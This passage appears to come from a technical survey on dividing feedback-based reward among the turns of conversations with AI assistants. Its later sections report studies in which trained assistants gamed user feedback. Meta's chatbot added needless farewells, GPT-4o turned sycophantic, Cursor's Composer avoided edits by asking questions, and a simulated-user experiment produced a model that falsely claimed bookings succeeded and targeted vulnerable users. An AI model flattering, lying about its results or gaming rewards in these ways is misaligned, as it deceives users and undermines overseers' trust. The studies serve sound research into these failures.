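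There is some evidence that better diagnoses lead to better assistants. Deng and colleagues added DeFA to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis of the same kind of runs. The closest result for changes to the weights is the self-distillation experiment in the previous section, where the model improved more when it also saw the final outcome and a diagnosis of each action.

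Neither experiment started from users' complaints, and nobody seems to have compared penalizing only the traced turn with broadcasting the penalty to every turn in the same conversations. Until someone does, a cautious trainer would begin with complaints that name the fault, when the trainer can check the log for both what the user said and what the assistant wrote down. For other complaints, the trainer can replay the conversation from the suspected turn to see whether correcting that turn would have changed the outcome.

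## Measuring a turn's effect by replaying the conversation

To replay a conversation, a trainer goes back to an earlier turn, has the assistant do something else there, and continues to a new ending. This follows from defining a turn's credit counterfactually, as the difference between the conversation's rating and the rating it would have received with another turn in that place. Tracing a complaint finds a turn that looks wrong, and a replay estimates how much that turn lowered the rating.

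As with the repair in the first section, the result depends on the comparison: what the other turn is and how the conversation goes on after it. For turn 2 of the restaurant booking, where the assistant silently recorded Thursday, three reasonable choices give these results:

| Replacement for turn 2 | What follows an error | Rating with Thursday | Rating with the replacement | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
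| Records Tuesday | Always a repair | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Records Tuesday | A repair half the time | −1.25 | 0 | −1.25 |
| The assistant's usual mix, with Thursday 20% of the time | A repair half the time | −1.25 | −0.25 | −1 |

The last row is the advantage. It agrees with the first row only because of the numbers in the example.

Zhang proves that the average difference between replays is an unbiased estimate of this credit if both versions start from the same restored state, continue under the same rules, and are scored by the same rules. The state includes more than the text, so to replay the booking, a trainer needs a copy of the reservation system with the same tables free. Otherwise, the replay might book real tables or fail for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

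### The procedure and its cost

A trainer can divide the rating of a recorded conversation with T assistant turns as follows:

1. Cut the conversation just before turn t.
2. Have the assistant write a new turn t, have a user simulator reply, and let the two continue to the end.
3. Have the simulator or a judge model rate the ending.
4. Repeat this K times and average the ratings, which estimates the value just before turn t.
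5. Do the same for every turn, then subtract each average from the next one. For the last turn, subtract its average from the user's actual rating.

With enough replays, the averages for turns 1 to 6 of the booking are −0.25, −0.25, −1.25, −1.25, −1.25 and −1.25, and the actual rating is −1. The differences are 0, −1, 0, 0, 0 and +0.25, which are the advantages. (To exclude the effect of the real user's next message, the trainer can have the simulator answer the recorded turn too.)

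A replay from turn t needs T − t + 1 new assistant turns, so K replays from every turn need

K × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = KT(T + 1) / 2.

For T = 6 and K = 8, dividing one rating among the turns requires generating 168 assistant turns, plus the simulated user's messages. That many turns would make 28 complete new conversations. A 64-turn task with the same K would require 16,640 assistant turns.

Zhang and colleagues, in their work on emotional support, rejected trees of replays because the number of branches grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. That is true if every branch splits again at every turn. For example, eight alternatives at each of six turns lead to 8⁶ = 262,144 endings. Dividing one recorded conversation's rating among its turns only requires branches from the recorded turns, so the number of turns to generate grows with the square of the length.

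Eight replays per turn are enough to find a serious fault but not to measure small effects. Ratings from the start of the booking have a standard deviation of 0.51, so an average of eight has a standard error of 0.18. The credit for turn 2 is −1 with a standard error of 0.20. The correct credit for turn 1 is zero, but its standard error is 0.26, so this routine question can easily get as much credit as the repair by chance. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take about 210 replays per turn, or 4,410 assistant turns. Zhang recommends measuring the noise directly by repeating branches that should be identical.

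A trainer who already suspects turn 2 can replay only from just before it and just after it, which takes 8 × (5 + 4) = 72 assistant turns. *RTPO* (2026) also branches at a shared turn boundary. It samples several versions of the turn, called "siblings", and continues each one to the end of the conversation. A sibling's credit is its result minus the siblings' average. The siblings share the same history, so earlier turns can't cause differences between their results, but later errors can. For example, a sibling that records Tuesday may still get a bad result because of an error in turn 4.

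### A fault, a repair and their joint effect

Replacing one turn at a time gives credits that may not add up to the rating. In the booking, the other four turns are routine, so only the fault and the repair affect the rating. Without the fault, the rating would rise from −1 to 0, so the fault's effect is −1. Without the repair, it would fall from −1 to −1.5, so the repair's effect is +0.5. The two effects add up to −0.5, but the rating is −1.

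They interact because the fault costs 1.5 if nobody repairs it and only 1 if someone does. The repair is worth 0.5 after a fault and nothing otherwise. One way to get a correct sum is to start from a conversation with neither turn and add them one at a time:

| Order of adding the turns | Fault | Repair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault first | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Repair first | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average of both orders | −1.25 | +0.25 | −1 |

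The last row contains the Shapley values, which come from the theory of how partners should share the proceeds of joint work. For T turns, the Shapley value of turn i is

Σ [ |S|! × (T − |S| − 1)! / T! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every subset S of the other turns, |S| is the number of turns in S, and v(S) is the expected rating when the conversation keeps the turns in S and replaces the rest with default versions.

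*SAVOIR* (2026) applies Shapley values to whole utterances in social conversations and lists four properties that make this division fair. The credits add up to the total, turns with identical contributions get identical credit, a turn that never changes the result gets zero, and credits for two separate results can be added together.

This kind of fairness requires a rating for every combination of turns, including ones that make no sense. The table assumes that users would give 0 if the assistant apologised and rebooked without having made an error. If puzzled users gave −0.2 instead, the fault's credit would change to −1.15 and the repair's to +0.15, even though no such conversation takes place. The rule also counts both orders equally, even though a repair can't precede its fault. Adding the turns in the order they happened already gives credits with the correct sum, so a trainer who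 only wants that doesn't need the average.

Shapley values also ignore how often the assistant takes an action. The repair's Shapley value of +0.25 equals its advantage only because this assistant repairs half of its errors. If it repaired 80% of them, the value before turn 6 would be −1.1 and the advantage of a repair would fall to +0.10, but its Shapley value would still be +0.25. Shapley values are a reasonable way to explain one rating to a person. For a policy gradient step, the advantage is the more natural choice, and the advantages don't need to add up to the rating.

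A conversation with T turns has 2^T combinations, which is 64 for six turns and about a million for twenty. Simulating each combination eight times would take 512 conversations for the six-turn booking.

### Shapley values for language-model rewards

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide the reward for a single reply among its words, phrases or sentences. It scores the reply repeatedly with an ordinary reward model, blanking out different parts each time. To save computation, it groups the parts by grammar and mostly keeps or blanks out whole groups, so the number of scorings grows with the square of the number of parts instead of exponentially.

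The table shows the average reward after training, over five runs for each method.

| Task | Whole reward at the end | Equal shares | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summarising online posts | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The reward model that supplied the training signal also produced these scores, so they may overstate the improvement. Other language models, used as judges, rated the Shapley-trained model's replies higher than those of the model trained with the whole reward at the end in 61% of comparisons for summaries and 56% for instructions.

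Cao and colleagues note that the method depends on a reward model that can sensibly score incomplete text. The method is harder to apply to conversations, because blanking out turn 1 of the booking would leave the user answering a question the assistant never asked. A trainer would have to simulate new user replies for each combination of turns, which would take as much computation as full replay.

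### Judging a reply by the conversation it leads to

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) used short replays to train an assistant. For each candidate reply, a user simulator and the assistant continue the conversation several times, and the reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations. The score combines task success, a penalty for length and a judge model's rating of how well the assistant engages the user. In training, Wu and colleagues sampled three continuations per reply, each at most two turns long, with GPT-4o-mini as the user.

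This reward estimates Q without subtracting V, which does no harm when the trainer only compares candidate replies at the same point.

Looking ahead can change how replies rank. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user never requested. Another reply first asks what the user wants. A judge that sees only the replies prefers the code, but the question scores much higher after the conversation continues for two turns.

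Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on writing, coding and mathematics with simulated users. The table includes one of their four trained versions.

| Measure | Untrained | Untrained, prompted to ask questions | Trained on replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: overlap with the target document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding: tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

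Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. They report that satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained assistant and that its users finished 10.4% faster than users of the untrained one. Some still complained that it asked for information they had already given. On a separate set of questions, the trained assistant asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

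Looking further ahead generally helped in the writing task, but Wu and colleagues chose two turns to balance that benefit against cost. In the restaurant booking, two turns would be too few unless the scorer could read the form, because a continuation from turn 2 would stop at turn 4, before the assistant reads out the confirmation.

### A map of clarifying questions

Another way to reduce the number of replays is to share them between conversations that reach the same point. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) did this for clarifying questions in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*. They took 4,930 detailed requests to a commercial assistant and removed information from them, so they knew exactly what a good questioner should find out. Their training method, DialogGRPO, builds a map of possible conversations for each request before training begins.

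Each point on the map is the set of facts the assistant has learned so far. At each point, a strong language model that can see the missing facts proposes several questions, and a simulated user reveals a fact only when asked for it. The method merges conversations that uncover the same facts in different orders. With four missing facts and one fact revealed per question, merging reduces the full tree from 65 points to 16.

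A question's reward is the sum of two terms. The first is the number of new facts the question uncovers, up to a limit and multiplied by a constant. The second is the average result of K paths sampled from the next point on the map, where a path's result is the quality of the final answer minus a penalty for each question. The method then compares each question with the others at the same point. All the simulation happens in advance, so training doesn't need a user simulator.

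The trained 27-billion-parameter model drew out missing information for more than 88% of the vague test requests. In a separate analysis of real requests that lacked important information, existing models asked a question in fewer than 11% of cases.

Merging conversations with the same facts works here because the facts learned so far largely determine what the assistant should ask next. It would be unsafe for the booking, where the user may already be annoyed in one conversation but not in another with the same facts.

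### Learning the effect instead of simulating it

A trainer can also have a model predict a turn's effect from finished conversations. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained such a model, called a critic, and let it read the reference solution, which the assistant can't see. In their programming task, the assistant has up to ten rounds to find out what a simulated colleague wants, then writes a function that must pass ten hidden tests.

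The critic learns implicit rewards from pairs of conversations about the same task, much as in iStar, except that its input also includes the solution. A turn's score is the average of its token scores. Then the assistant writes 16 candidate replies at each turn, the critic ranks them, and the assistant learns to prefer replies from the top half to those from the bottom half. This stage needs no further user messages, real or simulated.

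| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% |
| Preferring better conversations as a whole | 34.4% |
| Critic without the reference solution | 31.2% |
| Critic with the reference solution | 40.4% |

Without the reference solution, dividing credit among turns worked less well than treating each conversation as a whole. The critic also needs a lot of data. With 3,000 training conversations instead of the full 15,000, even the version with the solution did worse than the whole-conversation method.

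Real conversations rarely have a reference solution, but later messages can supply part of one. A critic for the booking could take "I said Tuesday" as input when scoring turn 2. It could also be trained on logs of real users, although Zhou and colleagues used only simulated users. The critic would still have to estimate the value of replies that no user received.

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates just one user reply per draft. The assistant writes a draft, predicts how the user will respond and revises the draft until it predicts approval. After the conversation, the trainer has the simulated user reply to each discarded draft. These counterfactual replies train the assistant to predict users better, but the method still gives every turn the credit of the whole conversation.

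The method reached 79.6% accuracy in collaborative mathematics, compared with 74.1% for ordinary GRPO. With the reward held fixed, learning to predict replies reduced the number of user replies by 8% in coding and 17% in writing. Encouraging the assistant to ask more clarifying questions lowered its score in all three kinds of task.

A single counterfactual reply is useful only when the user can see the problem, which rules out turn 2 of the booking.

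### The user is no longer there

The main objection to replay is that the person who gave the rating doesn't take part. A simulator writes the user's new replies, and usually a simulator or judge also rates the new endings. Wu and colleagues describe their rewards as causal effects because they change an assistant reply and observe what follows in a simulated conversation. Zhang, however, classifies such results as relative to the model that produced them.

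In the procedure above, the actual rating affects only the credit of the last turn, where it can introduce an error. If the simulator rates every ending 0.3 too generously, the errors cancel for turns 1 to 5, because each credit is the difference between two simulated averages. For turn 6, the trainer subtracts a simulated −0.95 from the real −1, so the repair gets −0.05 instead of +0.25. Having the simulator rate the recorded ending too would remove this error, but then the calculation wouldn't use the real rating. The trainer could still use the real rating to choose which conversations to replay and to test whether the simulator's ratings match those of real users.

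Simulated users tend to be easier to please than real ones. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared about 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones about the same tasks. They tested seven simulators, including UserLM, which was trained on real users' messages. The others were general models playing a user, and the table includes two of these, each with the simple instruction to act as a human user. The last column shows the percentage of the simulated users' feedback labels, such as "explicit positive feedback", that would have to change to match the real distribution.

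| User | Words per conversation | Difference in feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 659 | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 418 | 45.4% |

The role-playing models gave much more positive feedback than real users and revealed more about themselves. UserLM was closest to real users on most measures, but it had an advantage because some of the test conversations came from the same collection as its training data. It wrote less than real users and was poor at deciding when to end a conversation.

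### What training against a simulator does to real users

These differences matter if they change how the trained assistant treats people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained the same 3-billion-parameter assistant against several simulators, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages.

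In one study, 283 people saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance, while the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%.

A test with the training simulator would have missed this. The table shows judges' scores out of 100 in simulated conversations, and how often each assistant beat the untrained one on WildBench, a set of tasks from real users.

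| Simulator used in training | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the fine-tuned user | Wins on WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing | 88.5 | 72.9 | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, with real opening messages | 87.6 | 78.2 | 59.9% |
| Role-playing, with varied personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 88.7 | 82.5 | 68.4% |

All four trained assistants look about equally good with the role-playing user but differ by almost ten points with the fine-tuned one. Using a stronger model as the role-playing user gave no significant improvement, while a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the win rate on WildBench to 75.0%.

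The result seems to conflict with *CollabLLM*, where people did prefer an assistant trained with a role-playing user. The two studies gave people similar writing tasks but used different assistants, simulators and rewards. *CollabLLM* rewarded each reply for what followed it, while Suh and colleagues gave one reward to the whole conversation. That might explain *CollabLLM*'s better result, but neither study tested the effect of this difference alone. Training with a role-playing user can evidently help real users, but an assistant that does well with the simulator won't necessarily do well with them.

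### Which credits can be trusted

Replay is most reliable for finding serious errors, especially when a program can check the result. In the booking example, a trainer can check that the form has the day the user asked for, however polite the simulated user is, so the simulator only has to keep the conversation going. Suh and colleagues found no significant difference between the role-playing and fine-tuned simulators in mathematics and coding, where answers are usually right or wrong, but this may be partly because training with either simulator didn't improve the assistant's problem-solving much.

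Some bias in the simulated ratings is also tolerable when the effect is large. If half of the simulated users didn't notice that the day was wrong, turn 2 would get only half the blame but would still clearly be the worst turn.

Credit for a repair, a question or a change of tone is less reliable because it depends on how patient the user is. If the simulated user rates an uncorrected error −1 instead of −1.5, the repair gets no credit. The gaps between the two simulators in Suh and colleagues' study were largest in creative writing, role play and editing, where success depends most on what the user likes.

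Longer replays are riskier too. When Suh and colleagues tested assistants with the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained with a role-playing user fell further behind as the conversation went on. They suggest branching from real conversations and simulating only a few turns. In the booking example, a trainer would have to balance keeping the replay short against including the three turns it takes for the wrong day to become apparent.

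## Checking whether credit went to the wrong turns

Every method described so far assigns a number to each turn, and wrong numbers look as plausible as right ones. Meta's chatbot provides the clearest example of misplaced credit in a product with real users.

### Farewells at Meta

Users of the chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart. Han and colleagues trained on hearts because they predicted better than thumbs-up whether a new user would still be active in the second week. Their reward model was trained on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. Its input included up to ten earlier turns, but each label applied to a single reply.

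Users often gave a heart to end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one as the average message. Someone who puts a heart on a goodbye after a helpful chat is probably thanking the assistant for the whole chat, but the reward model credited the goodbye.

Han and colleagues then compared three versions of a Llama 3 model, each on at least a million user prompts. The versions differed only in how heavily their training weighted predicted hearts relative to helpfulness and safety.

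| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that got a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Follow-up questions at the end of a reply | Usual rate | About half | About half |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |

Hearts rose by 28% with the larger weight and by 10% with the smaller one. Helpfulness scores from another reward model fell by 16% and 4%, respectively. With the larger weight, the assistant sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. With the smaller weight, it had no such loops but still said "bye" almost three times as often as before.

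The extra farewells explain little of the gain in hearts. Per million replies, the version with the larger weight had about 20,800 more farewells and 280 more hearts. If a farewell gets a heart 0.2% of the time instead of the usual 0.1%, the extra farewells account for about 21 of the 280. A more cheerful tone probably contributed more, since the largest gains came in role play, relationship support and companionship.

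Shorter conversations could also raise the figure, because it counts hearts per reply. If 1% of conversations end with a heart, then 0.1% of replies get one when conversations average ten turns, and 0.128% do when they average 7.8, even though no more users are satisfied. A developer should therefore count hearts per conversation too.

Han and colleagues suggest that future work count the heart reward only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. A goodbye would then earn credit when the user is leaving but not in the middle of a request. This should prevent premature farewells, but it wouldn't credit the earlier turns that earned the user's thanks.

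They also recognised that a reward model may not be able to distinguish late feedback on the last reply from late feedback on something earlier. In an early experiment, they trained a reward model on separately labelled replies instead of pairs, and its accuracy dropped by only 3%. But each label in that dataset was about the last reply, so the experiment didn't test feedback on a whole conversation.

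### Errors to expect

Misplaced credit tends to produce the same few errors. A developer can count most of their signs in the logs without relying on ratings.

| Error | How it arises | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding farewells | Users react at the end, so the last turn collects credit for earlier ones | More goodbyes, shorter conversations |
| Rewarding flattery | Praise pleases at once, while bad advice does its harm after the rating | Ratings rise but factual accuracy doesn't |
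| Punishing the turn that reveals a fault | The user objects right after learning of the fault | Vaguer confirmations; fewer complaints but as many wrong bookings |
| Punishing repairs | Repairs occur in conversations that have already gone wrong | Fewer corrections after an objection |
| Discouraging clarifying questions | A question costs the user effort now and helps several turns later | More guesses, and more users restating their request |

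Besides rewarding flattery, user feedback can penalize valid refusals. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to such refusals because users rarely react warmly to them. Filtering these examples out of the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward.

Turns that repair a mistake need credit for the later results they lead to. *TCPO* (2026) gives delayed credit to turns that don't improve the result immediately. It compares the best result reached after such a turn with the best results reached after comparable turns. In the restaurant booking, this would favour an apology that leads to a correct rebooking over one that doesn't.

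A shared penalty can also punish the turns before a fault. *TRACE* (2026) describes five failed searches in which an agent had already found the answer, then lost it after one more tool call. In those cases, the penalty would apply to the steps that found the answer as well as the step that lost it.

*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) lists several training methods that reward useful clarifying questions, for example by simulating future turns or measuring how much information a question brings in. But a reward can also encourage too many questions. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking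 questions, which avoided any penalty for bad code. The team noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. Developers therefore need to check whether the answers changed what the assistant did next, as well as count the questions.

### The GPT-4o episode

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

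According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresh data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not measure how much the thumbs-based reward contributed on its own.

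OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal used in training, so it was poorly suited to finding a flaw in that signal.

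OpenAI's two accounts of the episode don't discuss how training divided credit among turns. When a user enjoys a flattering reply and gives it a thumbs-up, the rating goes to the right reply. The episode is therefore good evidence that the feedback was a poor signal, but almost no evidence that credit went to the wrong turns. Assigning credit more precisely might even have made the flattery worse.

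The earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That is closer to a credit assignment problem. If a user follows bad advice and regrets it a week later, the data usually contains only the earlier rating, and no method can assign unrecorded regret to a turn.

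Ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude have a similar weakness. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as those where Claude wrote complete messages for the user to send to a partner. These conversations got a thumbs-up more often than average, but approval was below average when users had already acted on the advice or judgments. Some users who had sent the messages later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". When a user rates the advice can therefore matter more than which turn receives the rating.

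### Learning to mislead users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. In one task, which resembles the restaurant booking, a user asks for a ticket and the assistant's booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the assistant admitted the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of travelling, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

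The training method scored each conversation by adding up the user's feedback on every message. It then treated all the assistant's replies in the best conversations as good and all those in the worst as bad. This gives every reply in a conversation equal credit, but conversations in the experiment lasted only one or two turns, so there was little room to credit the wrong one. The lie received credit because it earned the user's approval. As in the GPT-4o episode, the problem is mainly with the feedback signal. The experiment also shows that training can punish a turn that reveals a fault even when credit goes to the right turn, because an uninformed user really does prefer the lie.

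Filtering the data helped only partly. When a second model removed harmful conversations before training, the assistant no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. In a therapy task where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change.

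In a successor study, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the emotional reactions of simulated users and varied only the share of those users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts by people describing a conflict. An online community had already judged whether each writer was at fault.

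Before training, the model told 34% of at-fault writers that they weren't in the wrong. That share rose by three to four points for every ten percentage points of validation-seeking users in training, and didn't change without such users. The model still distinguished at-fault writers from others as well as before, but it endorsed both groups more readily. The share rose almost as much for writers who explicitly asked for honesty (11 points) as for those who didn't (13 points). The rule for assigning credit was the same throughout, so it can't explain the differences.

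These experiments may exaggerate how readily people reward flattery. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real users were less so.

### Planting a known fault

Before training, a developer can test a credit method on conversations with a known faulty turn. The developer takes a successful conversation, inserts an error into one turn and has a user simulator continue from there. A good method should give the altered turn the lowest credit.

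Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) describe a method for single answers in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. A language model alters the answer by swapping a cause with its effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing a name or number with a related one, or reversing a logical condition. It also writes three possible complaints. One gives the correction, another only identifies the problem, and the weakest just rejects the answer.

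The small model Qwen3-8B fixed more faults when the user's complaint was more detailed. Asked to improve the altered answers, it fixed 49% of the faults with no complaint, 60% when the user said only that the answer was wrong, 66% when the user identified the problem and 81% when the user gave the correction. Testing a credit method only with detailed complaints will therefore overstate how well it works on vague ones.

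People should check a sample of the planted faults. In a manual check, 92% of the altered answers to technical questions were really wrong, but only 59% of the altered creative writing was.

For the restaurant assistant, the developer would change Tuesday to Thursday in the form. The user should discover the error immediately in some conversations, three turns later in others, and not at all in the rest. In a separate set of conversations, the assistant should record the right day and the user should change their mind. This set exposes a method that blames a turn in every badly rated conversation.

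The results should include the average credit for the fault, the confirmation and the repair, as well as how often the method finds the fault. The test should also include a few natural errors, since planted ones can leave traces that make them easier to find.

### Shuffling the credit

A training method can improve an assistant even if it credits the wrong turns, because it may also change the size or the spread of the credit. A developer can test whether placement matters by moving the same credits to other turns and training again.

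Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter model on retail customer service. In each run, they collected one batch of conversations and trained every version on it for a single update. A program measured how much of the required database change each conversation achieved. The table shows average scores on held-out tasks, over five runs for most versions and four for random turns.

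| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Success or failure only | 0.484 |
| Partial progress, equal credit for all turns | 0.563 |
| Partial progress, credit on the turns that made it | 0.510 |
| Partial progress, credit on random turns | 0.513 |

Crediting random turns, shown in the last row, did just as well as crediting the right turns, and equal credit did better than both. Without that row, a developer might have concluded that crediting the right turns helped, because it beat the success-or-failure signal by 0.026. The comparison shows no benefit from placement, but it is too noisy to prove that placement made no difference.

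This happened because progress showed up almost entirely in one turn. In 98% of conversations, the database changed only at the final write, but success required five to eight tool calls, such as looking up the customer and the order, so crediting one turn neglected the rest. The result applies to tasks where a program checks the final state, and it comes from a single update, which doesn't show what longer training would do. It also suggests treating success and failure differently. Concentrating blame may be right because one fault can ruin a booking, but a successful booking depends on many turns.

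A developer can run the same control by training three versions on the same conversations. The first uses the method's credits, the second uses those credits shuffled among the turns of each conversation, and the third uses equal credit for every turn. In the booking example, the credits 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, +0.25 might become 0, 0, +0.25, 0, −1, 0 after shuffling. If the shuffled version does as well as the original, the placement isn't responsible for the gain. With FACA, shifting the reactions by one turn removed the gain, which suggests that the gain depended on placement.

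Another control swaps credits between conversations of the same length but keeps each credit at the same turn number. If the swapped credits work as well as the originals, the original credits may reflect only a turn's position, for example that turn 2 tends to be worse than turn 3, regardless of what the assistant says there.

### Labels from people and replays

Human labels provide a more direct check. Two people should independently mark the turn where the error entered, with the tool calls visible and the method's credits hidden. Their agreement limits how much a comparison with the method can reveal. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

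κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two people agree on the faulty turn in 70% of six-turn conversations. If both choose each turn equally often, they would agree by chance in 17% of cases, and kappa is 0.64. If both choose the last turn 80% of the time and spread their other choices evenly, chance agreement is 65%, and kappa is only 0.15. Most of their agreement could come from a shared habit of blaming the last turn.

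Developers could also check credit against users' own turn scores, for which model judges are a weak substitute. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.36 with users' scores, compared with 0.33 for reusing a score from the same user's most similar history. At finding dissatisfied turns, the best judge had an F1 score of only 0.37. Users' scores measure satisfaction rather than fault, so a developer needs users' labels for tone and clarity and the log for hidden errors.

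Replays can also provide a reference for checking credit, if they agree with each other. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) tested whether they do, using 172 turns from an agent doing simulated household tasks. For each turn, Zhang tried the agent's original action and four alternatives, and ran 16 continuations from each. Zhang then repeated the procedure with new random seeds, for a total of 27,520 continuations.

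The two sets of measured effects correlated at 0.74, but their rankings of the turns correlated at only 0.33. Replays seem to identify a few large effects fairly well but rank the many small ones poorly. The rankings agreed better within single runs, with a median correlation of 0.60 across the runs where Zhang could compute one. Only three of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero.

A further test shows why random turns make a good comparison. On 30 failed runs, Zhang used a credit score to choose a turn and replays to choose a better action there. This raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points compared with repeating the original action, but by only 3.3 points compared with choosing the turn at random and still using replays to choose the action. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing a better action, and the remaining 3.3 points could be due to chance.

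### Where model judges fail

Human labels are expensive, so developers often have a language model produce the labels instead. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a model judge can tell that a problem has been fixed. They had a model revise a faulty answer twice, once with the user's feedback and once without it. They kept the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better, without showing it the feedback.

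| Faulty answers | Model that revised them | Cases | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34% |
| From real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54% |
| Planted faults | Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 55% |
| Planted faults | Qwen3-8B | 574 | 81% |

Ties count as misses, but they made up only 3% to 6% of the natural cases. In the 34% group, the judge preferred the unfixed answer 63% of the time.

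The low figures for real conversations may partly reflect errors in the answer key rather than errors by the judge. Another model prompt was used to label which answers had fixed the problem, and its labels agreed with human labels at a kappa of only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted faults. The planted cases are therefore more reliable, but the judge still missed the fixed answer in 45% of them when the revisions came from Gemini 3 Flash.

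The judge could recognise the faults in an easier test, choosing the original answer over the same answer with a planted fault at least 96.6% of the time. Revised answers also differ in style and completeness, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge gave too much weight to style.

Models also judged less accurately when they couldn't fix the fault themselves. Gemini 3 Flash preferred the fixed answer in 88% of cases where it could fix the fault on its own, but in 72% of those where it needed the user's feedback. A key made by a model is therefore least reliable in the cases where user feedback adds the most.

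A bad key can reverse the ranking of two credit methods. Suppose each case has two possible answers, and that one method is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, with errors independent of the key's. The table shows how often each method would agree with the key.

| Accuracy of the key | Agreement with the 90% method | Agreement with the 60% method |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 75% | 56% |
| 54% | 53% | 51% |
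| 34% | 37% | 47% |

With the 54% key, the methods look almost the same, and with the 34% key, the worse method looks better. If the method and the key come from the same model, they will share mistakes, which will make the method look better than it is.

A model can still help build a key if it is asked a narrow question. "Does the form contain the day the user asked for?" is much easier to check than "Which turn was worst?" The model should see the user's complaint and the tool calls, and people should check its answers on natural cases.

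### Choosing a method

To choose a method, a developer should first consider whether the rating reflects the outcome. If a program can check the result, the developer should use that check alongside the rating, especially when the user couldn't see the result. The developer should then choose the method based on the most specific evidence available. The table lists the most specific evidence first.

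| Available evidence | Reasonable method | Most important check |
|---|---|---|
| A complaint names the fault and the log confirms it | Trace the fault to the turn where it entered, and penalise or correct that turn | Planted faults with late complaints |
| A complaint only rejects the result | Search the recorded requirements or replay from suspected turns, and act only if one stands out | Comparison with randomly chosen turns |
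| User messages react to results that the user could see | Add reaction scores to the outcome with a small weight | Reactions shifted by one turn |
| Many fresh ratings and nothing more specific | Give all turns equal credit, or train a scorer for long conversations and subtract the value before each turn | Shuffled credits |
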